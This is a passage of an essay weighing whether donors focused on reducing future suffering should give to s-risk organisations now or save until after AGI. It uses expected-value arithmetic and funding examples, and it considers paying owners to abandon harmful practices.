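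Because budgets are low, the first few grants may also do an unusual amount of good. Suppose the whole field spends $3 million a year today and will spend $30 million a year shortly before AGI. With logarithmic returns and equally good opportunities in both periods, a dollar does ten times as much good today as it will then. For a donor who earns 5% a year for two years, waiting would be better only if opportunities became about nine times as good at the same level of spending.

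But s-risk work may not attract ten times as much money. The Center on Long-Term Risk cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% after a funding shortfall, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts. In 2025 it lost its executive director and later its research director, and set aside most of its community building. A donor with cash in reserve could help a good organisation survive a similar crisis. That is a stronger reason to save than an extra 5% a year, although a larger reserve inside the organisation would serve the same purpose.

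Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. If one of them changed its priorities, an independent donor could make a large difference, but only if she knew the field well enough to notice in time.

In its appeal for 2023 funds, the center said this was a particularly good time to donate to it, compared with the past and probably the future. Tomasik, who advises both the center and the smaller Center for Reducing Suffering, preferred the latter in a June 2022 note, reposted in *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Grilo, 2024). He thought both did important work but that the Center for Reducing Suffering needed the money more.

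### Savings in the futures where people suffer most

The usual test treats S as the chance that a donor can still use her savings. This can mislead a downside-focused donor, because she most needs the money in the worst futures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her property survives AGI, but 90% of all expected suffering lies in the other 30% of futures, where a dictator or a misaligned AI has taken control. Her savings would then be available only in futures that contain a tenth of the expected suffering.

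We can adjust the test by reasoning from its definitions. If a dollar of direct work today reduces suffering by the same percentage in every future, saving is better when

**G × s × m > 1**

G is still the growth of her money, and s is the share of all expected suffering that lies in futures where she can still use her savings. The multiplier m is how many times larger a percentage of that suffering a dollar would prevent then than a dollar prevents today. If her money grows by 10% before AGI and s is 0.1, m has to be above 9. If she made a tenfold return on AI shares, with the same s, m would only have to be above 1.

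Some people argue that humanity should first make sure it survives, and leave its wiser descendants to decide what to do about suffering. Gloor replies that descendants wise and careful enough to do this would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. Saving has the same problem, because a donor is most likely to keep her property under careful and lawful rulers. Direct work before AGI might affect who gains power, or what their AI systems refuse to do. Manifund's advice to spend while humans still have some power is therefore especially relevant to such a donor.

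But terrible things also happen in countries where property is secure. Factory farming is legal in most of them, and its owners can use courts and banks as other business owners do. If future suffering comes mainly from ordinary businesses that use artificial minds because they are cheap, s could be closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. With s at 0.8 and 10% growth, m would have to be only about 1.14. The case against saving depends heavily on whether a donor expects the worst suffering to come from tyranny and war or from indifference.

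### The risk of making things worse

Direct work on s-risks could increase suffering, while money in a broad share index probably has little effect on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks can backfire, and it is studying when attempts to promote safe bargaining might undermine it. The center also discusses s-risks cautiously in public, which limits how quickly it can recruit.

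Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average it does 0.1 units of good. If two years of research could raise the chance of success to 75%, the average would be 0.5, five times as much. If a donor waited for the research, her money grew by 10% in that time, and she had a 30% chance of still being able to use it, she would do 1.65 times as much good in expectation as by funding the project now. If the research raised the chance of success only to 60%, she would do 0.66 times as much by waiting, so she should fund the project now.

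Tomasik considers learning the most important reason for patience. After many years of study, his estimates of how much good a project does still change by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 or even 100, and he thinks they may change from positive to negative. But he also thinks people learn a great deal by trying things. Somebody also has to do the research that would raise the chance of success from 55% to 75%, and the answer may never become clear if everyone keeps their money in shares while waiting for it.

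The same uncertainty favors some grants over saving. A donor could pay for research into which projects might backfire, or work that leaves people free to change course, such as making AI systems easier to correct. She would have more reason to wait before funding a large public campaign about s-risks or asking AI companies to adopt an untested bargaining method.

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding suggests that even if views that judge actions by their results give people no guidance, they can go on reducing suffering by trying to have the right attitudes and to act as a compassionate person would. His argument doesn't concern the timing of gifts, but by extension, a donor who follows it has less reason to hold her money until she can predict the far future, since she doesn't need the prediction to act well.

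### Paying others to give up harmful practices

Savings could also give a downside-focused donor something to bargain with after AGI. The argument for this is theoretical. Most owners of resources won't want anyone to suffer, but they may use whatever method is cheapest, even if it causes suffering. If a harmless method costs them slightly more, the donor could pay the difference and prevent far more suffering than she could with only her own small share of the resources.

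Suppose that everyone uses a process that makes artificial minds suffer, and that a harmless process would produce 1% less. The donor owns 2 billionths of the world's wealth, the share that $1 million buys today. She could compensate the owners of 100 times as much, or 200 billionths, for switching to the harmless process. If that process produced only 0.01% less, she could compensate the owners of 20 millionths.

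We can compare this with direct work. Assume that $10 billion of direct work would prevent 1% of all expected suffering, so her $1 million would prevent a millionth of it. Assume also that her share of the world's wealth stays the same and that s is 0.1.

| Output that owners lose by switching | Suffering prevented by saving, compared with direct work |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 times as much |
| 0.1% | 0.2 times as much |
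| 0.02% | the same |
| 0.01% | 2 times as much |
| 0.001% | 20 times as much |

Saving can therefore be better for her even if she owns almost nothing, as long as the harmful practice is very cheap to give up. Donors who want to use resources themselves can't multiply their share in this way. The estimate for direct work is a guess, however, and the first $1 million in a field this small would probably prevent more suffering than the average million out of $10 billion.

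The cheapest bargains might happen without the donor. If owners could end terrible suffering for 0.001% of their output, many would do it voluntarily, and a government could require the others to. Gloor notes that almost everyone gains from a solution that removes the suffering from an otherwise good future and leaves the rest intact. The donor's money would matter most if the owners were indifferent, the law protected their practices, and few other people were willing to pay.

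The donor couldn't pay everyone to avoid causing suffering. A business might change its methods for a small payment, but someone who wants others to suffer would demand much more. Gloor worries about a future that gives everyone, including a few sadists, enormous resources to use as they like. A bargain that gave all owners complete freedom over their share could protect the donor's savings but also create an s-risk.

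If people knew that she would pay to stop suffering, some might also start harmful practices, or threaten to, so they could collect the money. She would need a way to reward people who gave up a practice they already found useful without rewarding those who started one for the money. She would also need proof that they had stopped, and courts or AI systems that could enforce the agreement for as long as the minds at risk might exist.

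Some direct work today would make these later bargains safer. If AI companies adopted negotiation methods that removed the reward for threats, a donor with savings could make offers after AGI with less risk of paying for extortion. But the companies would have to adopt those methods before their systems started negotiating on behalf of everyone else. If every downside-focused donor saved all her money for bargaining, none of them would fund this work in time.
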